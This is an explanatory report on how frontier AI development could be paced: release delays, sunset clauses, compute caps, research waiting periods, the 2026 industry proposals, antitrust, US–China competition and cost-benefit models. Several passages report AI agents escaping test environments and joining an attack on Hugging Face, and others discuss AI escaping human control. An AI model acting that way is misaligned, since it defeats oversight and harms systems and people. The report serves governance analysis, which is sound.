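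**A rival's release** of an equivalent model is the natural end of a delay meant to prevent misuse, but equivalence is hard to judge. In August 2026 GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, so a company that relied on the flaw-finding score would have ended its delay too early. This condition also lets the least careful developer decide when everyone's delay ends, and it does not suit measures against a model that may act harmfully by itself.

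In a treaty, a right to withdraw serves a similar purpose. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would give members time to respond. But withdrawal can be abused or disputed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still do not recognise its departure.

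### Sunset clauses and the burden of proof

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. It protects against restrictions that continue only because nobody gets round to lifting them. The US order against Anthropic in June had no published end date, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not give shutdown orders one either. In both cases, the company has to persuade officials to lift the order.

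Finke recommends combining a date with a condition. An agreement to cap the computing power used for training would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose criteria for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the criteria by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. The cap would give researchers time to learn which criteria make sense, but a member that wanted it gone might have a reason to block every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire.

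Five years is far too long to delay the release of a single model when others catch up in months, but the same structure could work on a smaller scale. For example, a government could delay a release for thirty days, and end the delay sooner if the developer fixed the reported weakness and outside testers confirmed the fix. To extend the delay, officials would have to publish what remained to be done and how much longer it should take.

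When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof. There is a good case for putting it on developers, because they have the models, the records and the staff who understand them. Anthropic itself recommends requiring developers to argue that their systems are safe and having third parties judge the arguments. But it is hard to prove that something will never cause harm, and an official who disliked a company could reject every argument it made.

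The burden of proof could instead depend on whether people can undo a mistake. If a government lets a closed model return too soon, the developer can switch it off again, so officials should have to justify each extension of the restriction. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer should have to justify releasing it before publication. A company planning to let AI run much of its own research is closer to the open-weight case, because if people lose track of how the next models were built, they may be unable to tell what went wrong, let alone reverse it.

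## Can the development of AI itself be slowed for a while?

A company that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it to build the next one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic's own researchers kept access to those models. METR thinks AI may account for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and that help does not depend on selling models.

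Withholding a model may even speed up research a little, because computing power that would have served customers can go to experiments. It also leaves outsiders less informed, since customers and most officials can't try the model and may not notice how far ahead of public models it is.

### What would slow development

A government could cap the computing power that a company uses to train one model. Finke points out that such a cap would not stop progress, because developers would keep finding better data and methods. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, in which a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, gives a rough idea of the effect. If computing power stayed constant, the yearly improvement would fall from 9 times to 3 times. This is half the usual pace, because a ninefold improvement would take two years instead of one. But if AI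 had already doubled the pace by raising the yearly gain in efficiency to 27 times, a company under the cap would still advance at one and a half times the usual pace. A cap that also covered experiments would slow it more, because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

A waiting period restricts AI-run research instead. For some time after training a model, the company is not allowed to use it to improve future models. The effect depends on how often the company finishes a new model. If it finishes one every 90 days and has to wait 14 days, its researchers can use the newest model for 76 days out of 90. With a 60-day wait they can use it for 30 days, and with a 90-day wait they always work with the previous model. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, which would keep them about three models behind. Researchers can still use older models while they wait, so on each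 day of waiting they lose only the newer model's advantage over the older one.

A company can also leave more time between models by starting its next pre-training run later. Its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the later run may produce a better model than the earlier one would have, making up for part of the delay.

| Limit | What inspectors would check | Main way round it |
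|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | chips, electricity use and logs of large training runs | better methods, or more post-training if the cap leaves it out |
| Use of new models in research | records of which model did which work | describing research on capabilities as safety work |
| Time between models | the start date of each large training run | further training of the existing model |

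Large training runs use so many chips and so much electricity that a government could probably find an undeclared one on its own territory. To check which model helped with an experiment, the government would need someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator. Even an insider would find some research hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant.

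### From a staff letter to a draft law

The proposals of 2026 became more specific over four months. "Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of 28 July, appeared with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because the signatories only wanted the US government to help develop tools for a slowdown that might become necessary later. Some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow down.

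On 12 September Amodei argued that companies should begin to slow down now. One reason was that AI had started to speed up its own development. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The plan had three steps:

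1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that others can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

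Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive agreed too, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed. But none of them had committed to a particular speed, and Hassabis said the details needed working through.

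The White House Accord, which most of these companies signed on 29 September, called for controls and audits but set no limit on speed. Basu reports that Amodei described it to journalists as only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

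In November Amodei outlined a law, based on five principles, that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh, a company would have to assess the risks each time a frontier model started training or internal use, and again before its release. Government testers, or outside testers licensed by the government, could block a model's internal training as well as its release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

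The other two principles concern speed. One is a waiting period meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not want to ban the use of AI to write routine code, which companies have done for years, and the waiting period is a way to separate that from full self-improvement. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The final principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

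Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and thinks that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but rejects the optimistic belief behind Amodei's plan that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that by trying to lead the industry, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

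### What companies have slowed

OpenAI has stopped work mainly in response to incidents. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a closed test environment.

Anthropic's November measures were different because, according to the company, no incident prompted them. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones, though the model may work on safety and security during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei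 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Unlike the pause in general releases, that delay restricts the company's own use of a model.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh reports that more than 100 others, including some of the company's most senior capability researchers, were following them. By the end of November, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving the staff may slow capability research more than the 14-day wait does, but Anthropic describes all these steps as experiments, so it could reverse them.

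Fourteen days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that it still stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if there were six more generations of models before AI escaped human control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. Even that overestimates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

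Six weeks matters more in an industry where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, do not appear to have announced anything comparable by early December.

### Why one company loses by slowing alone

Suppose two equally strong companies each decide whether to slow down or race. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 3 points and the other loses 3. Each company that races also raises the risk of a disaster, and this added risk lowers both companies' scores by 2 points. If both race, neither gets a lead and each loses 4 points. The table gives company A's result first.

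| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| **A races** | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (+1 instead of 0) or races (−4 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Several things could change the outcome:

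- **A penalty.** If the law fined a company more than 1 point for racing, slowing would be the better choice whatever the other company did.
- **A reward.** Slowing would also become the better choice if it earned a company more than 1 point in some other way. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors took an interest in those practices when candidates turned them down. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, which at least suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a disaster.
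- **Repeated choices.** A company that races gains 1 point once. If its competitor notices and starts racing too, both then lose 4 points in every later round. This works only if each company can see how fast the other is going, which is why verification matters so much.
- **A higher estimate of the danger.** If a company thought its own racing cost it more than 3 points in added risk, it would do better to slow down even if its competitor raced.

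The last possibility is central to a recent dispute over whether Anthropic and OpenAI should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander argued against this in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its favour. Häggström also supports it, reasoning that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Opponents argue that most of the danger would remain if one company stopped, because its competitors would continue. Both sides can accept the same table and still disagree about how much of the danger a single company can remove by stopping.

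### Agreements to pause together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify other developers. They would then pause related work too, so the first developer wouldn't fall behind by stopping.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
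- They agree with one another in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- They all hire the same auditor, and agree to pause if any company's model fails that auditor's tests.
- The law requires them to test and to pause.

A voluntary pause leaves each company's incentives roughly as they were, except that continuing development would harm its reputation. A shared auditor makes it easier for each company to trust that the others have stopped. Only a legal requirement would bind a company that never wanted to join.

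If the scheme had been in place during the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to warn its competitors as soon as it connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July. They would then have paused related work with groups of agents until somebody understood why OpenAI's had cooperated in an attack. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. But a competitor whose agents had behaved well would have lost weeks of work over another company's mistake, so companies would need to agree beforehand on what counts as related work.

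### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, or to offer it later. Amodei acknowledged this difficulty in September and wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within a week, lawyers had used both statements in a complaint under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

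*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers, and say that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that the agreement began to take shape with the July letter and that the companies largely formed it on 12 September, when the other executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The signatories of the July letter had mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

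The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement between companies to slow down. They don't object if a company decides to slow down by itself, or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation. The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, since nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty for breaking it. But the lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing the details that would make a slowdown work.

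Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators nevertheless tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

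As a middle way, regulators could explain what existing law already allows. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked contributors whether safety cooperation among competitors already fits within existing antitrust law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. One position it put to them was that existing principles make an exemption unnecessary. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

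Guidance has the advantage of being narrow. Regulators could approve the sharing of test methods and warnings about incidents without letting companies agree on prices or release dates. A broad exemption might protect all of these and be hard for Congress to withdraw. But guidance doesn't bind the courts or stop subscribers from suing. It also helps least with a shared limit on the speed of development, the part of pacing that most resembles ordinary collusion.

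A law that set the limit would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also answer the objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the industry shouldn't set its own pace. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

### The United States and China

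American legislation would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down, and wrote in September that if they slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will "pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". Anthropic has argued that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for how people develop and use it.

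The lead therefore limits how long American companies could slow down before Chinese ones caught up. Finke estimates the lead at about seven months. If American companies worked at half their previous speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, it would last about 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last about 28. If the lead is closer to the 93 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would last about six months at half speed.

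This calculation may be too pessimistic. If AI has doubled the pace of American research but not of Chinese research, American companies could return to their old speed without losing any of their lead. Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, so an American slowdown might slow them somewhat too. However, AISI found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were catching up in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories are being left behind.

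Chinese companies did not join the September calls. Berkowitz wrote the next day that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. Official language has since become more urgent. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. In the same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The two statements make it harder to claim that Chinese leaders don't see the danger, though neither commits China to slowing down.

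Amodei wants to negotiate with China and tighten export controls at the same time. Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports. If chip controls preserve the American lead, American companies can slow down for longer without falling behind. But the same controls may persuade Chinese officials that a joint slowdown is a way to keep their country in second place. The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is much easier than agreeing on how fast to develop AI because neither has to give anything up.

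An agreement on speed would have to be verifiable. Finke describes one possible system in which the countries jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development elsewhere by withholding its key. Without such a system, a country's main reason to comply would be the damage to its reputation if others caught it cheating. Inspections also carry risks, since inspectors who can see what a data centre is doing may learn military or commercial secrets.

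A cap on training is easier to check across borders than a waiting period, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. Checking a waiting period would require something like American evaluators inside Chinese laboratories and vice versa. But a cap loses much of its effect once AI makes research faster. It would also probably constrain American companies more than Chinese ones, because export controls already limit how many advanced chips China can buy.

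### The case against any slowdown

Opponents can accept that AI is speeding up its own development and still expect a slowdown to make things worse. They can argue that no length of delay is right, because two weeks would hardly matter and a delay long enough to solve difficult alignment problems might use up the whole American lead. They can also argue that the companies most worried about safety would slow down first, leaving the least worried to build the most powerful systems.

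A cap on training can also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because companies that have prepared can expand all at once. Society might find that jump harder to handle than steady progress. A cap would also delay the more capable models that safety researchers learn from. Amodei compared studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An opponent of a cap could say that today's models will look equally uninformative beside next year's, so researchers should get next year's models as soon as possible.

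On the night of 12 September, Sacks also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. After the election, Anthropic partly met that challenge by delaying a training run on its own, but it has not adopted the longer waiting period it recommends for everyone.

The argument about the American lead is strong against a long slowdown by one country, but much weaker against a six-week delay or a return to the pace companies kept a year ago. The worry about a sudden jump applies mainly to caps on training, and governments could reduce that risk by raising the cap in steps. The argument about research material counts against stopping altogether, but a slower pace would still give researchers new models and more time to study each one.

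The hardest disagreement is over how much a country gains by building the most capable AI systems first. If people can control these systems, it matters greatly which country has them first, and giving up even a few months of a lead could be a serious mistake. But if nobody yet knows how to control them, the leading country gains little and may be the first to suffer the consequences.

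## What does delay cost, and who bears it?

During a slowdown, people go without whatever the AI would have given them, and some may die waiting. Almost any such loss is worth accepting if the slowdown prevents a catastrophe, but the loss brings no benefit if it prevents nothing. How much people lose also depends on which measure a company or government chooses.

### Benefits that arrive later

Every measure delays some benefit. Restricting one tool affects only the people who need it, such as the biologists whose questions Fable 5 passed to a weaker model. Delaying a release denies customers the new model's improvements over the best one they can already use. Slowing development postpones everything that later models would make possible, including medicines nobody has thought of yet. Businesses noticed at once when Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June, but nobody can count the patients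 who would have lived if a model had arrived six weeks sooner.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much value customers lose to a delay, using a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. The scenario begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's software engineering. At full speed, the laboratory then needs 18 months to build AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. In the delayed version, the laboratory first spends a year on safety research alone, then develops the same models on the same schedule with its larger stock of chips, and uses every spare chip for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first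 two, because the laboratory doesn't serve them until it has finished. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose about 4% over five years and half of the first two years' value under a milder version of the plan. These figures depend on the scenario's guesses, but they show that a delay can take a small share of customers' value over five years and a much larger share over the first two.

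A laboratory can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers worsens their service now, while taking it from capability research delays new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that the choice depends partly on how much of a laboratory's computing power goes to research. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a share that high, cutting capability research harms customers less.

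Slowing research doesn't have to slow the use of AI. IFP, an American think tank, proposes moving staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work and to new applications of existing models. Many hospitals and factories still make little use of today's models, so they could gain from this shift.

### Ground lost to rivals

A company that delays a release may lose customers but can keep its technical lead. Slowing development shrinks that lead, though perhaps less quickly than one would expect. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns so much from their models and methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect. In the model, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader,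 and that help fades as the gap closes. The 81% follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody has measured it.

If both countries pause, one of them might secretly resume. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a country that cheated later could make the same progress faster. In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed after two years. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, and would need to spend more on monitoring. Gan calculates that the agreement would remain worthwhile to both for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring cost half as much.

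### The burst when a restriction ends

Under a cap on training, companies can still buy chips, which they also need to serve customers, and researchers can still come up with ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looked at how many past improvements in methods could have been developed under various caps on computing power, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

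When the cap ends, companies can combine the chips and ideas they accumulated during it. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, as in Anthropic's example, both would be nine times higher after a two-year cap, so a company's next model could be an 81-fold jump in effective computing power. Without the cap, the company would have made the same gain over several models, and people could have learned from each one before the next arrived.

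Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this reasoning to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China stop improving AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI-driven research five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, that period would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a year of change would take about two weeks. Companies would also have published methods that the agreement had forbidden them to use.

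Forethought leans towards the opposite design, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. That leaves less to release all at once. But better software is easier to leak to secret projects than better hardware, and it may produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

A faster recovery could reduce risk, because a laboratory would spend less time with each dangerous model before reaching the next. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, while a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month. That seems optimistic, since people need time to notice and repair a fault, however fast the models improve.

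The burst is mainly a problem with long caps on development. Delaying one training run by six weeks adds very little to it. Delaying a release doesn't cause a burst inside the company, although customers may see a larger jump in capability when the model comes out.

### Concentrated power and false confidence

When a company withholds a model but keeps using it, the company gains an advantage over everyone else. IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could give a company great economic power, or an edge in hacking and persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative. Anthropic's November pause in general releases creates such a gap. Selective access extends the advantage to chosen partners, as Project Glasswing did. A waiting period before a company may use a model for research has the opposite effect, because the public can get the model before the company's researchers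 are allowed to use it to build the next one.

Governments can concentrate power too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. Enforcing a long pause might also require a powerful system of control.

Any measure can make people feel safer than they are. In July, for example, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairs that had not stopped its agents. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a well-used five-year slowdown could reduce risk far more than a ten-year one that began before researchers had the kind of models they needed to study. Bostrom adds that a premature pause could leave people unwilling to support a later, more useful one. The evidence for these dangers is mostly argument, because nobody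 has yet tried a long slowdown.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how much a delay has to achieve. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 12 million lives, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by:

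12 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.0015, or about 0.15 percentage points

A month's delay costs a million lives and needs about a twelfth of that, or 0.012 points.

Whether 0.15 points is a lot depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. For someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about 1.5% of that danger. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should reject the delay even if it would remove the danger completely, because that would lower the risk by only 0.1 points.

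| Assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a fifth of deaths at once | 12 million | 0.15 points |
| Benefits build up over ten years, always a year late | 12 million, over ten years | 0.15 points |
| The same, but back on schedule after five years | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| A catastrophe also prevents 82 billion future lives | 12 million | 0.013 points |
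| There is a one-in-three chance that the time is well used | 12 million | 0.44 points if it is |
| The delay reduces no risk | 12 million | it never breaks even |

Benefits will probably arrive gradually, since new drugs need trials and factories as well as ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) calls such steps "weak links" and argues that they delay the large gains from AI. They may not delay the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link. But gradual benefits don't necessarily reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If AI saved 1.2 million more lives each year until it was saving 12 million a year, a one-year delay would mean 1.2 million more deaths in each of ten years. The total would be 12 million, the same as if the full benefit had been due at once and came a year late. Fewer lives would be lost only if later progress made up the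 lost time, or if trials were going to hold up the cures anyway.

Counting future generations makes delay much easier to justify, because they lose little if a long future begins a year later but would lose everything if it never began. This doesn't help justify a delay that achieves nothing. If a delay raises the risk, for example by leading to a sudden burst of AI progress, future generations lose the most.

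### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The simplest version of the model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, launching at once gives people longer lives on average when:

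(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Waiting is usually possible, and safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime while people go on dying of other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the wait that maximises average remaining life:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
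|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate speed. Waiting usually gains too little if the research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

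The rule behind the table is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is people's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ is their yearly chance with it, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With risk falling 10% a year, Bostrom's values give a threshold of about 19%, so if the risk starts at 20%, the wait is only eight months.

That result depends heavily on m₀. To get 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year. The actual number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today will die much later. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes several years. The basic model overstates the harm of short delays.

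Later versions add discounting, a better quality of life and the assumption that people value extra years less once they have many. In the version most relevant to temporary measures, safety research speeds up sharply once a fully capable system exists, because researchers can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to develop quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, it is usually better to delay deployment than to slow early research.

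Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits people who are young and comfortable.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's most important omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately left for other work. He also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

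### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long a society should use AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the central case, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. People value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing (log utility, in economists' terms), the best number of years to use AI is:

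1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 100 − 60 = 40 years

By then people would be more than 50 times richer, and they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the formula would give 50 − 60 = −10, and a negative result means never starting.

The answer changes sharply if the value of extra wealth declines faster as people get richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1 (log utility), the same method gives about four and a half years of AI and a total risk of around 4%, because someone who already lives well gains little from being 50 times richer and could lose their life.

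Bostrom accepts more risk mainly because superintelligence in his model would extend lives as well as create wealth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that Jones's model also favours rapid AI growth if people expect large gains in life expectancy. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, with economic growth of 30% a year and moderate risk aversion and discounting, developing AI is worthwhile only if the one-off chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The models give such different results because they value the benefits differently, so better measurements of AI risk would not resolve the difference.

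Jones's growth model leaves out safety research, so waiting never makes AI safer in it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's average income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases considered, even without counting future generations. A delay is one way to spend that money, and it has to be weighed against options that don't hold back AI, such as funding more safety research.

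### Do slowdown proposals serve the leading companies?

Days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it came second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic had not delayed selling its shares. Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that hindered it. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. A voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws and give companies time to earn back what they have spent.

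Some of the evidence supports the charge. Rivals would have to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic's share price jumped when it announced its training delay. A rule that limits how fast every company may improve would also keep the leader in front, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability would let others catch up.

Other evidence counts against it. Anthropic slowed some of its own work when several competitors had announced nothing similar. Amodei's proposed law would spare most small companies and let states be stricter in most areas. EconoTimes also suggests that a pause could be a convenient public excuse for models that had stopped improving. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which makes that hard to believe. Many people with no stake in the leading companies also want a slowdown, including signatories of the 2023 letter.

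On balance, Anthropic seems worried about AI but unwilling to give up its position. Its own waiting period is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. Self-interest may explain which measures a company proposes, but each measure should still be judged by its effect on the risk.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

Simple rules that apply to every frontier company make it harder for officials to favour or punish one of them. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company could be required to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave about 5% for improving capabilities. Each company would have to publish its safety research, so a company that disguised capability work as safety work would mostly help its rivals. But the rule would also let companies earn more from their existing models, which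 critics suspect is part of what the companies want.

A limit on the risk each company may create would be closer to the real aim, but somebody has to judge that risk. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several outside assessors and keep each assessor's weight the same for every company.

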